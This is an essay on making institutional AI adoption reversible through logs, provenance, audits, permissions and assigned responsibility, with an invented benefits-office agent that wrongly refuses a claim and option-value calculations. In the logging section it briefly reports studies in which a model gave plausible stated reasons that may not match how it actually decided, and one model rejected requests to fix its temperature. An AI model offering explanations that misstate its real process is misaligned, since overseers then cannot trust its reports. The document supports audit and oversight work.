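# Reversible institutional design for AI: logs, provenance, audits, permissions and responsibility

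## What makes an institutional decision reversible

Reversible institutional design means arranging an organisation's decisions so that the organisation can later find out that one of them was wrong, stop it, and correct it without more expense or disruption than it can bear. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because councils, hospitals and banks adopt AI systems before anyone knows how well those systems will work there or what harm they may do. Accountants, security engineers and administrative lawyers used most of the tools, such as records, audits, limited permissions and appeals, long before anyone applied them to software that makes decisions.

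David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, named the underlying problem the dilemma of control. People can easily change a young technology but know too little about its harms to say what to change, and by the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the car. Designers could easily have altered it in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these harms, but the car is very hard to change.

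Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". If such a decision turns out to be wrong, people discover it quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and cheap to undo. Croy objects that nobody can estimate the cost of this flexibility early in a technology's development, when the advice is supposed to apply.

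### Noticing, stopping and repairing

Collingridge's definition covers discovering a mistake and removing the harm it causes. For an institution that runs software every day, it helps to divide removal into stopping the faulty process and repairing the damage already done, because these require different tools and often different people. The institution then needs to be able to notice that a decision was wrong, stop it and repair its effects, and it can have any two of these abilities without the third.

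*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's AI system reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Even if the company keeps excellent records and switches the system off within the hour, it has only noticed and stopped the fault. It cannot repair the disclosure, because the recipient has already read the email.

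A housing department might use software that ranks families for flats and gives too few points to parents who share custody. Staff spot the error in the first month and can correct any family's score by hand. But the ranking function comes in the same package as rent collection, the contract offers no way to turn off one without the other, and the people who used to rank families have moved to other jobs. So every morning staff correct the wrong scores the software produced overnight. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains that a developed technology has clearer implications but resists efforts to reshape it, though people may still be able to monitor it. More monitoring would not help the housing department, because it already knows what is wrong.

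Another imaginary office, which handles school meals, has an off switch for its eligibility software and a fund for back payments. But its records contain only the word "declined", and declined families rarely write in again, so the office never finds a reason to stop the software or repair the harm.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) mention an applicant in Australia who could not get information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected intellectual property. Such an applicant has little chance of telling whether a subsidy is correct, even if the authority could.

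The abilities apply to both single and standing decisions. An institution may want to reverse one refusal, or its choice to let software refuse people at all. Cobbe and colleagues, drawing on English administrative law, argue that reviewers need to be able to examine both the individual decision and the whole process behind it. Problems often start outside the statistical model, in the purpose someone chose for it or in a bad assumption about how staff would use it. An office that overturns refusals on appeal but never examines what keeps producing them has made only its single decisions reversible.

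### Restoration, compensation and revision for the future

An official who promises to put something right may mean restoration, compensation or revision for the future. Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before an action. Compensation, such as a refund, makes up for an action when nobody can fully restore the earlier state. Revision for the future changes the rule only from today and leaves past decisions standing.

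The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) separate a state's duty to stop a wrongful act from its duty to undo it, so a state that has stopped still owes reparation. One article requires the state to cease the act if it is continuing, and to offer guarantees against repetition where circumstances require them. Another requires it to re-establish the situation that existed before the act, unless restitution is materially impossible or its burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of choosing it over compensation.

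The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Principles for Remedy*, which guide British public bodies on complaints, use a different baseline from the rule for states. If possible, the body should return the complainant to the position they would have been in without the poor service, and otherwise it should compensate them. Suppose an office wrongly cuts off a monthly payment in March and finds out in June. Restoring the earlier record starts the payments again, but it does not supply the missed months or cover the late fee that the recipient's landlord charged in May. The ombudsman's standard covers all of this, so the office will need to provide both restoration and compensation.

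The same principles ask public bodies to extend a remedy, where appropriate, to other people who suffered from the same fault. Revising a rule only for the future protects the next applicant but does nothing for the people the old rule already harmed. This is sometimes defensible, for instance when the past errors were tiny and tracing them would cost more than they did. Often, though, an office revises only for the future because it cannot find the earlier cases.

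Reversibility is a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a range from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with strict irreversibility as the end point. Where an action falls depends on how long its impacts last, what it costs to revoke, and whether something else can substitute for what was lost. A late payment is a fairly good substitute for one made on time, but a poor substitute for a lost home. The degree also depends on who is affected. A payment three months late is a small correction in the office's accounts, but it may mean eviction for a tenant with no savings.

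### A benefits office with an AI agent

In an invented example, a city benefits office that helps people pay their rent has bought an AI agent, which is an AI system that can act through tools, such as by sending messages or changing records, as well as produce text. The agent reads claims and supporting documents, writes to claimants to ask for missing documents, and changes payments in the office's payment system. The software around the AI model, called the harness, runs the agent, carries out its tool calls (requests to send a letter or change a record, for example) and usually writes its log. The supplier is the provider because it developed the system and placed it on the market. The office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

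In March a claimant renews her claim and sends in a payslip that includes arrears, because her employer had underpaid her over the winter. The agent mistakes the total for her normal monthly wage and concludes that she is above the income limit. It wrongly refuses the renewal and sets her payment to zero, and nobody in the office knows about the mistake yet.

How the office can respond depends on what it set up beforehand. A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes automatically while a system runs. Here it might include entries for opening the payslip, filling in the income field and changing the payment. A provenance record shows what an output came from, which process produced it and under whose authority. For the refusal, that means the payslip, the versions of the model and the income rule, and the order that let the agent decide renewals. In an audit, someone checks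 claims about a system against evidence.

A permission allows a party to do something, such as change payments up to a certain amount. A grant is a permission for which the office has recorded who may do what, and within which limits. Delegation means passing authority to another party, who then acts on the delegator's behalf. Responsibility, in the sense that matters for repair, means that a named person or body has a duty to act and must answer for the result.

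Chains of delegation can be long in software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that calls another agent. Tallam argues that existing authorisation systems typically reduce such a chain to its most recent caller. In the benefits office, staff would then be able to trace a payment change only as far back as the payment tool.

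### Who asks what after the refusal

In June the claimant complains. Five people now want answers, and they want different ones.

| Person | Questions after the wrong refusal |
|---|---|
| Claimant | Why did the office refuse me? When will I get the money, and who pays the late fee? |
| Caseworker | Which documents did the agent read, and what did it do in my name? Can I overturn the refusal today? |
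| Manager | How many other renewals went wrong in the same way? Can I stop the refusals and keep the payments running? |
| Software supplier | Which version was running? Did the fault lie in the model, the harness or the office's own income rule? |
| Outside auditor | Did the office follow its own policy? Could anyone have altered the records since March, or left something out? |

No single document will serve all of them. Cobbe and colleagues use the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's model of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public. The actor gives an account to the forum, which discusses it and can impose consequences. What counts as a useful account depends on the forum. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can make a process opaque. The claimant would learn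 nothing from a printout of every log entry since March, while the supplier's engineers may need all of it.

People often use accountability, auditability and auditing interchangeably, but Nian and colleagues distinguish them. Accountability is the goal, which an institution reaches when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for any violation. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone who was not present to check claims about what it did. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. If the city hires auditors for a system that lacks auditability, they will be unable to tell whether it complied with policy.

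Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions. But auditability may still fall short of accountability as Bovens understands it. The three questions Nian and colleagues pose after an incident are what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. These all concern what has already happened, and they do not include the manager's question about stopping the refusals or the claimant's question about her money. If an auditor proves the refusal wrong but nobody has to act on the finding, the claimant remains unpaid even though the city's office is auditable.

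The parts of a reversible arrangement therefore depend on one another, roughly in the order in which the June complaint would require them. The log lets the caseworker see that the agent mistook arrears for wages. Provenance records let the manager find the other renewals in which the agent applied the same rule to the same kind of payslip. Without them, the office can correct only the cases of people who complain. If the log is sound, an auditor can then check the office's statement that the fault affected forty cases. Separate permissions let the manager withdraw the agent's power to refuse claims while it continues to ask for documents, and a limit set in advance would have kept the number of affected cases from growing from forty to four hundred. Recovery involves restarting the payments and settling losses that can't be reversed. Someone has to read the log, order the search and approve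 the money, and unless the office assigned those duties before March, everyone involved can reasonably assume that they belong to someone else.

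## When keeping a choice open is worth its cost

An institution pays to keep records, train staff to take over from its software and negotiate a way out of its contracts, even if it never reverses a decision. Sometimes the money would do more good elsewhere. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to tell when keeping a choice open is worth the cost. They were studying wild land, which a developer can destroy before anyone has measured its value.

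Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced what economists call quasi-option value, the expected gain from being able to use information that arrives later. A decision-maker obtains it by not committing irreversibly at the start. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land and two periods. An owner who develops the land in the first period cannot undo it in the second. An owner who waits learns at the start of the second period whether development or preservation is worth more, and picks the better one.

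In ordinary cost-benefit practice, an analyst replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and then chooses. Fisher admits that he has done this himself. If D and P are the later benefits of developing and preserving, and E means an average weighted by probability, this analyst expects the larger of E[D] and E[P]. The owner who waits expects E[max(D, P)], because he chooses after seeing which benefit is larger. Quasi-option value is the difference:

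E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The value of learning the truth before choosing cannot be negative, since an owner can always ignore what he learns and do what he would have done anyway. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because someone who cares only about average results would still pay for it.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, applies the idea to a forest. Clearing the forest for farms is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if the ecological benefits turn out high and 60 if they turn out low. An owner who waits to find out can keep the forest if the benefits are high and clear it if they are low. But the chapter adds that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

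### The benefits office does the sums

Suppose the benefits office had made this calculation before it bought its AI agent. Adopting the agent gains 10 in the first year. After that the agent either works well and gains 60 more, with probability 0.6, or works badly and loses 50, with probability 0.4. The office could adopt the agent irrevocably, or wait a year and decide then. It could also adopt the agent now and pay 4 for good records and staff who can still assess claims by hand, so that it could reverse the decision later. Reversing it would cost another 5.

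| Choice | Agent works well | Agent works badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irrevocably | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 26 |
| Wait, then decide knowing the truth | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| Adopt with a way back, and always notice the fault | 10 + 60 − 4 = 66 | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 | 40 |
| Adopt with a way back, and notice the fault half the time | 66 | −21.5 on average | 31 |

Waiting is better than irrevocable adoption, even though the office gives up the first year's gain of 10, because the office never adopts a bad agent. The size of the quasi-option value depends on the definition. Fisher's definition compares waiting and learning (36) with waiting and then deciding on the averages (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 50 = 16), which gives 20. The OECD's compares waiting and learning with the best immediate commitment (26), which gives 10. The OECD's figure is lower because it subtracts the first year's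 gain from the value of the information, while Fisher's measures the value of the information alone.

All this assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original argument makes this assumption, because the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. They call this independent learning. A benefits office can learn something by watching other cities, but it may not find out how the agent handles its own claimants' payslips until the agent reads them, so reversible adoption may be the only practical way to learn this. If a year's wait reveals the truth only with probability w, waiting is worth 16 + 20w, and it beats irrevocable adoption only when w is above one half.

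### A rule for when an exit is worth having

Let p be the chance of a bad outcome, q the chance that the office notices it, L the loss if nobody does anything, r the cost of reversal and k the cost of upkeep. Compared with irrevocable adoption, a way back costs k in every case. It saves money only if the agent works badly and the office notices, which happens with probability p × q. The office then pays r instead of losing L. So a reversible arrangement is worth more than an irrevocable one when

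p · q · (L − r) > k

If the office always notices the fault, the left side in the example is 0.4 × 1 × 45 = 18. Subtracting the upkeep of 4 leaves an advantage of 14, which is the gap between 40 and 26. If the office notices half the time, the left side falls to 9 and the advantage to 5. The exit stops being worth its upkeep when q drops below about 0.22. If waiting does reveal the truth, the office would have to notice the fault at least 78 per cent of the time for the exit to beat waiting.

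When q is zero, the left side is zero, however large the loss and however cheap the exit. The school meals office is in this position. It pays to maintain an off switch, but because it records only the word "declined", it will never have a reason to use the switch. An exit is worth nothing without information about when to use it, so an institution with a fixed budget may gain more from better logs than from a cheaper exit.

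The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the office abandons a good agent by mistake with probability f. It then loses the later gain of 60 and pays 5 for the reversal, so false alarms cost it 0.6 × f × 65, or 39f, on average. One false alarm in ten good cases would cost 3.9, nearly as much as the upkeep. If the office notices real faults only half the time, a false alarm rate of 13 per cent cancels the exit's advantage over irrevocable adoption.

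The rule also assumes that reversal comes in time to prevent the entire loss. In the benefits office, some of the harm happens between the refusal in March and the complaint in June. If half the loss occurs before anyone notices, the office can save only 25 − 5 = 20, and the left side falls from 18 to 8 even with certain detection. When nobody can repair the harm, as when a stranger has already read a confidential email, an exit can only prevent similar harm in the future.

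L also depends on whose losses the office counts. If it counts only its own money and leaves out the harm to an evicted tenant, L may be so low that the office would rationally spend nothing on noticing its mistakes. Nobody knows p before adoption, so the office should try the rule with several guesses for p and see whether the answer changes.

### When more learning favours committing now

Intuitively, an institution that expects to learn more next year should keep more choices open this year. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined this idea by comparing decision-makers who face the same uncertainty but expect better or worse information before their second decision.

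Anyone who would keep an all-or-nothing choice open when expecting a vague report next year would also keep it open when expecting a precise one. Similarly, a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways, which can never be turned back into farms, will pave less at first if he expects better information later. But only information that could change the later decision has this effect. If two possible findings would both lead the planner to pave no more land, it makes no difference whether he can tell them apart. Likewise, a monthly accuracy report adds nothing to the value of an exit if the office would keep its agent at every accuracy the report could plausibly show.

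In Epstein's savings model, expecting better information does not always justify keeping more choices open. A person divides her wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn something about next year's rate of return before deciding how much to save then. Saving more now keeps more choices open, but better information also makes her future more secure on average, so she can afford to spend more today. Expecting better information makes her save more if she mainly wants a large total and will accept uneven spending from year to year, but less if she wants each year to be about as good as the last.

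Narain, Hanemann and Fisher defended the original intuition in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). One of Epstein's apparent exceptions is a firm that must order machines before it knows its selling price but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting better information sometimes makes the firm order more machines, which looks like a bigger commitment. Narain and colleagues reply that the firm wants flexibility in its output, and that when workers can't easily replace machines, owning more machines widens the range of output it can choose later. They accept the savings case as a real exception but call it special and probably unimportant in practice. In their simulations, it came from the wish for steady spending rather than a dislike of risk.

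Public services may be less special than this suggests. A benefits office can't pay half its tenants this year and make it up to the others next year, so it has good reason to keep its service about as good from year to year. If it is deciding how much of its budget to hold back for replacing its software, expecting to choose with better information next year could justify holding back less. But the choice between an irrevocable contract and one with an exit is a yes-or-no decision, closer to Epstein's simple case, where more learning does favour flexibility.

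### Why changing course gets more expensive

The calculation so far uses a fixed cost of reversal of 5, but in practice this cost usually grows. Path dependence means that early choices tend to make later alternatives harder to adopt, whatever their merits.

The economist Brian Arthur explained in the 1980s how this can happen through increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to the next adopter as more people adopt it. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B. Suppose people who prefer B value it at 2 more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer B will choose A, so B never recovers. A few chance arrivals at the start can therefore settle the outcome, possibly in favor of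 the technology that would have served everyone worse in the long run.

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David offered the QWERTY keyboard as a real example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. David thought this had kept a better layout, designed by August Dvorak in the 1930s, from spreading. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists repaid the cost within days. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the Navy experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. They also cited a government test in the 1950s that found no benefit from retraining experienced typists.

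Liebowitz and Margolis weakened QWERTY's standing as an example of a market stuck with an inferior product, but an institution can face high switching costs even if its first choice was good. Once the benefits office's staff have learned the agent's screens and three other departments have built their forms around its output, replacing it will cost more than it would have in the first month, however good or bad the agent is. Supplier lock-in and law add to the cost. Winter and Bullock remark that regulatory regimes are stickier and more path-dependent than people expect.

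Path dependence also makes it easier to express Collingridge's dilemma of control in terms of the rule. Early on, the cost of reversal (r) is low, but so is the chance of noticing a fault (q), because few faults have appeared. Both rise over time. Suppose that in the first month the office has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing that the agent works badly. The left side of the rule is then 0.4 × 0.2 × 45 = 3.6, which is less than the upkeep of 4. Three years later the chance of noticing is 90 per cent, but reversal costs 45, so the left side is 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.8 and the exit fails the rule again. If the office had spent its upkeep on keeping the cost of reversal at 5 until it could see the faults, the left side would be 16.2. An exit that looks wasteful in the first month may therefore be worth paying for, provided the office keeps the cost of reversal down and gets better at noticing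 faults.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. Their argument depends on four premises.

They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They do not defend this assumption, and they concede that most of their recommendations will have been redundant if progress stalls. The possibility is enough for their argument, just as a 0.4 chance of a bad agent is enough to give the benefits office a reason to care about an exit.

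Winter and Bullock also assume profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, and how society should respond. Uncertainty favours keeping options open only if someone can reduce it. Winter and Bullock meet this condition by putting information-gathering at the top of their list of policies.

Their third assumption is that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. They compare it with nuclear technology. Someone may think governments overregulated nuclear power stations and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons freely.

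Finally, they hold that building the capacity to govern such systems takes years. This premise separates their argument from Arrow and Fisher's. The owner of a forest keeps his options by leaving the trees alone, but a government that does nothing loses options, because when it wants to act it will have no experts, no secure channels for confidential reports and no legal authority to ask for them. To keep the option of acting later, it has to invest in that capacity in advance.

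The policies they favour mostly raise q, the chance of noticing. They want companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information confidentially to a government agency, with auditors checking both the policies and the companies' compliance. The burden can be very small. They estimate that a US rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want to protect employees who report serious dangers even where no law has been broken, since releasing a dangerous model may be legal. They want the government to fund its own testing of AI models, help companies secure their models against theft, and recruit experts, perhaps with a reserve corps of people from industry whom it could call on in an emergency. They prefer flexible legal definitions that an agency can update.

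They apply the same reasoning to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate removed from a bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have repealed the ban once it was in place, or replaced the lost state laws with federal ones. Congress can still override state laws later, when it knows which of them cause trouble. Leaving the states free was therefore easier to reverse, although a company that had to comply with many different state laws in the meantime would not recover the money it spent doing so.

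### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Defenders of precaution think this is too little. Winter and Bullock reject a hard version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may take a risky action without first proving it safe. They argue that regulation can do more harm than the danger it prevents. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating.

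Some scholars make a more serious objection, that even a small chance of an unlimited loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any limited benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the total risk, since authoritarian states would continue the research, and that powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes. These are reasonable doubts about whether a ban would work, but they don't show that waiting for better information is safe. If the first clear sign of the danger is the catastrophe itself, nobody can reverse it, and the option to regulate afterwards has no value. The case for precaution is therefore strongest where harm would be permanent and arrive without warning. Supporters of precaution could accept everything on Winter and Bullock's list and still want some activities stopped now.

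A government also can't justify an early restriction simply by pointing out that it will know more later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose use may cause damage later, such as a product that could turn out to be toxic. They found that expecting scientific progress leads people to cut back sooner only if their prudence, roughly how strongly uncertainty makes them set something aside for the future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues dispute that this condition is strictly necessary, but even if they are right, expecting to know more is not enough by itself to justify a restriction.

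Winter and Bullock also argue that people who want an international ban on frontier AI development should support smaller measures in the meantime, because a ban has no realistic chance soon, while California and New York have already passed transparency laws. This is convincing as long as the smaller measures don't use up the little legislative time available, but they might when only 27 laws pass in a year.

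The libertarian writer Adam Thierer and others defend "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone. Winter and Bullock take the evidence for this view seriously. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives through air pollution, and they note that the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete almost at once. But they argue that people who want no new rules usually assume, without saying so, that AI will never become powerful enough to need them.

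A libertarian can accept that AI may become that powerful and still object that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. Winter and Bullock's claim that their policies place only a negligible burden on companies leaves out the harm from false alarms, when an overeager agency stops good projects. Testing and confidential reports help an agency tell safe systems from dangerous ones, so they should reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers. But broad powers to halt development give it more chances to make a mistake. Winter and Bullock seem to agree, since they left an expansion of emergency powers off their list for fear of government abuse.

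### Delay, upkeep and the decision to act

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should put off action on global warming until the science improves. Delay avoids spending that nobody can recover, but the warming that happens meanwhile is irreversible too. Delay in AI policy carries a similar risk. Winter and Bullock point out that once a foreign power has copied a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, it can use the model's capabilities as it likes. If that happens while a government is still preparing to regulate, the government can't get the weights back. In the benefits office, delay might mean another year in which overworked staff pay claims late and some tenants lose their homes. If that harm exceeds 10, waiting is worse than even irrevocable adoption.

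Keeping options open also costs money. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on it, because even a 5 per cent chance of a positive effect on something as important as transformative AI would repay the cost many times over. But a 5 per cent chance of making a tiny difference to an enormous problem may still be worth very little, so the size of the effect matters as much as its probability. Governments also have few AI experts, and assigning them to one project takes them away from another. The argument is a good reason to spend far more than governments do now, but they can't use it to choose between two projects that both have some chance of working.

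The stakes are much smaller for ordinary institutions. There is little evidence on how much options are worth, and the few estimates the OECD found were all environmental. In a study of Costa Rican forests, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the forests' ordinary benefits right. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about water quality at an Iowa lake, reluctance to give up another year of learning came to more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvements. A council that spends heavily on exits but guesses at how many claims its agent gets wrong is probably misdirecting its effort.

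Someone must also decide to use the option. A reader who commented on Bullock's article liked its distinction between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, and called the decision the harder problem. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. Such a rule lets people make part of the decision early, before anyone's money or reputation depends on it. Somebody still has to judge whether the condition has occurred, and Winter and Bullock accept that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

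For this reason, q should be the chance that an institution notices a fault and then acts on it. If the benefits office notices nine bad agents in ten but its managers act on only half of those cases, q is 0.45, and the exit's advantage over irrevocable adoption falls from 12.2 to 4.1. The managers would find it harder to put off the decision if the office had agreed before March to suspend refusals whenever claimants won more than, say, one appeal in ten.

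## What an AI system should log

The school meals office recorded too little to notice its software's mistakes. Recording everything would cause different problems, because a benefits office's log would then contain payslips, addresses and a minute-by-minute account of its staff's work. The office can choose what to record by starting from the decisions a reviewer will later need to make.

### One refusal, field by field

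Suppose the claimant's payslip showed €2,310, made up of her usual wage of €1,450 and €860 of arrears. The monthly income limit is €1,800, and the agent refused her renewal on 14 March. When she complains in June, reviewers will need the following fields.

| Field | Entry for the March refusal | What a reviewer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The payslip, with its arrears line | Did the office have the right information? |
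| Retrieved documents | Income rule, version 7; last year's renewal | Did the agent use the rule then in force? |
| Model, prompt and settings | Model release, standing instructions, harness version | Did a recent change cause the fault? |
| Tool calls with arguments | Set monthly wage to 2,310; set payment to 0 | At which step did the mistake happen? |
| Permission relied on | The order that lets the agent decide renewals | Did the agent have authority to refuse? |
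| Human interventions | None | Did a caseworker check the refusal? |
| Result | Renewal refused, payment stopped, letter sent | What does the office have to put right? |
| Time | 14 March, 02:10 | Which rules and appeal deadlines apply? |
| Shared identifier | A reference that the payment and letter systems also store | Which payment and which letter came from this decision? |

The log needs separate fields for the inputs the claimant supplied and the documents the agent retrieved. If the agent retrieved last year's renewal, which gave her wage as €1,450, it had the information to catch the mistake but didn't use it. If it never retrieved the renewal, the supplier may be able to fix the fault by making the agent retrieve it.

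A reviewer who reads "payment updated" in a log learns only that something changed. If the log also includes the arguments of the tool calls, she can see that the agent entered 2,310 as the monthly wage before it set the payment to zero, which means that the agent misread the payslip and the income rule was fine. The permission can matter just as much. If the order let the agent decide renewals only when income had changed by less than a fifth, the refusal was unauthorised as well as wrong.

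The field for human interventions should contain an entry even when nobody intervened. A blank could mean that no caseworker reviewed a refusal, or that one did and the software failed to record it. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, so a missing review would count as an event.

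Without a shared identifier, someone has to match the agent's log to the payment system's records by time and amount. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, does not solve this. The June 2025 version of its specification advises the software on the agent's side to log tool use for audit, but does not define a format for the log. The protocol's request numbers have to be unique only within one session, so the same number can recur in a later session. An office that relies on the protocol has to add its own identifier and get each tool's supplier to store it.

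### What the agent did and what it wrote about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a reviewer can't assume that this text explains the decision. Han (2026) argues in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that a plausible explanation may not reflect the process that produced the decision. In one of Han's tests, a commercial model judged 32 invented financial cases thirty times each and gave its usual answer for the case in 959 of the 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a clear credit application for further review instead of approving it, and gave a sensible argument based on a single missed payment.

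Anyone who saw only that run would have found nothing odd in it. Han acknowledges that one run can't show how often this happens. But it does show that a model can give good reasons for different answers to the same case.

Tool calls are better evidence than the model's reasoning because the harness records them as it carries them out, and the payment system keeps its own record. A reviewer can compare these two records, neither of which the model wrote, but has nothing similar to check the reasoning against. Tool calls don't show why the agent misread the payslip, though, so the benefits office should keep the stated reasons as a hypothesis to test. Han tested stated reasons in a simple credit model by changing one factor at a time. Each of three changes turned a denial into a referral, as the reasons predicted. The office could give its agent the same payslip without the arrears and see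 whether it approves the renewal.

### Why running the agent again is no substitute

That test works only if the office still has the version of the model that made the refusal. Han fitted a credit model to 5,808 loan records, then refreshed it with a larger set of 7,745 without changing the code or the thresholds. The two versions ranked applicants equally well overall but reached different decisions on 23 of 1,937 test applications. The old version denied one applicant with a score of 0.5580, above the denial threshold of 0.55, while the new one scored the same applicant at 0.5488 and made a referral. An auditor who had only the new version could not reproduce or explain the denial.

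If another company hosts the model, the office may be unable to keep the old version. Han gave the same 32 cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The third release decided three cases differently from the first, and the fourth differed on another set of cases. The newest model in the study also rejected requests to set its temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

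The log should record how agents are arranged around the model as well as the model's version, because the arrangement can change the decision. Han ran a small model alone and then in a chain of ten agents. Each arrangement gave the same answers every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. They might agree more often with a larger model. Even so, an office that adds a second agent to check the first should log that as a change to the system.

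Identical records can also be misleading. In another test, a small model produced the same records every time, but it approved all 32 real credit applications it received, including 12 that Han's earlier credit model had denied. Han recommends keeping the model itself where possible, along with its settings, the exact responses from its tools, the messages between agents and the policy thresholds. If the provider won't release the model, the institution can delegate less to it or run a different model on its own machines.

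### How much is enough

Han describes auditing as an inverse problem, in which a reviewer works back from a decision and the surviving records to the process that produced them. A case passes through several stages and ends in an action Y. The full sequence of stages is the trace T, and the retained records are B. The standard of evidence, σ, determines which differences between traces matter, and [T]σ is the trace with the other differences ignored.

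Han calls an arrangement "σ-reversible" if a reviewer can recover [T]σ from Y and B. "Recoverable" would be clearer, since the definition doesn't involve undoing a decision.

Han then shows that the trace is recoverable only if

H(B) ≥ H([T]σ | Y)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The left side is the information in the retained records, and the right side is the reviewer's remaining uncertainty about the process once they know the decision.

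Suppose the benefits agent can reach a refusal by eight equally likely routes, such as a misread payslip, a missing document or a wrong household size. A reviewer who knows only that the agent refused has 3 bits of uncertainty, because log₂ 8 = 3. A reason code that splits the routes evenly leaves four, or 2 bits. Two more codes that each halve the remaining routes would identify the one the agent took. A code that only distinguishes one route from the other seven is much less useful. It usually leaves seven routes, so it removes only about half a bit on average.

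How much the log must record also depends on who will use it. If four of the eight routes involve income and four do not, a one-bit code recording whether income was involved is enough for a caseworker who only needs to know which team should reopen the claim. The supplier's engineer, who has to find the fault, still needs all 3 bits to identify the exact route.

Han notes that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because H(B) counts all the information in the records, including information unrelated to the process. A log full of random reference numbers could hold hundreds of bits but no information about the route. The uncertainty left after someone has read the log, H([T]σ | Y, B), has to be zero. Han nevertheless uses H(B) to define the "Verifiability Gap" in bits, so an office with a useless log could measure its gap as zero.

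Another problem with the definition is that H([T]σ | Y) is an average over all decisions, although Han presents the gap as a property of a single decision. If nine claims in ten are approved by one standard route, and the tenth is refused by one of eight equally likely routes, the average uncertainty is only 0.3 bits. Any evenly split yes-or-no field would satisfy the condition, yet it would leave an average of at least 2 bits of uncertainty about which route led to a refusal. An office should therefore check its refusals separately.

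No real office can list every route with its probability, but it can check whether two cases that need different corrections would look the same in the log. It should check the earliest steps first, because Han also shows that once an earlier stage loses information about a case, later stages cannot recover it. If one agent summarises the payslip as "monthly income 2,310" and passes only that summary to another, the second agent's records will not show the arrears.

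### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the benefits agent would normally count as high-risk if its city were in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, gives the current wording.

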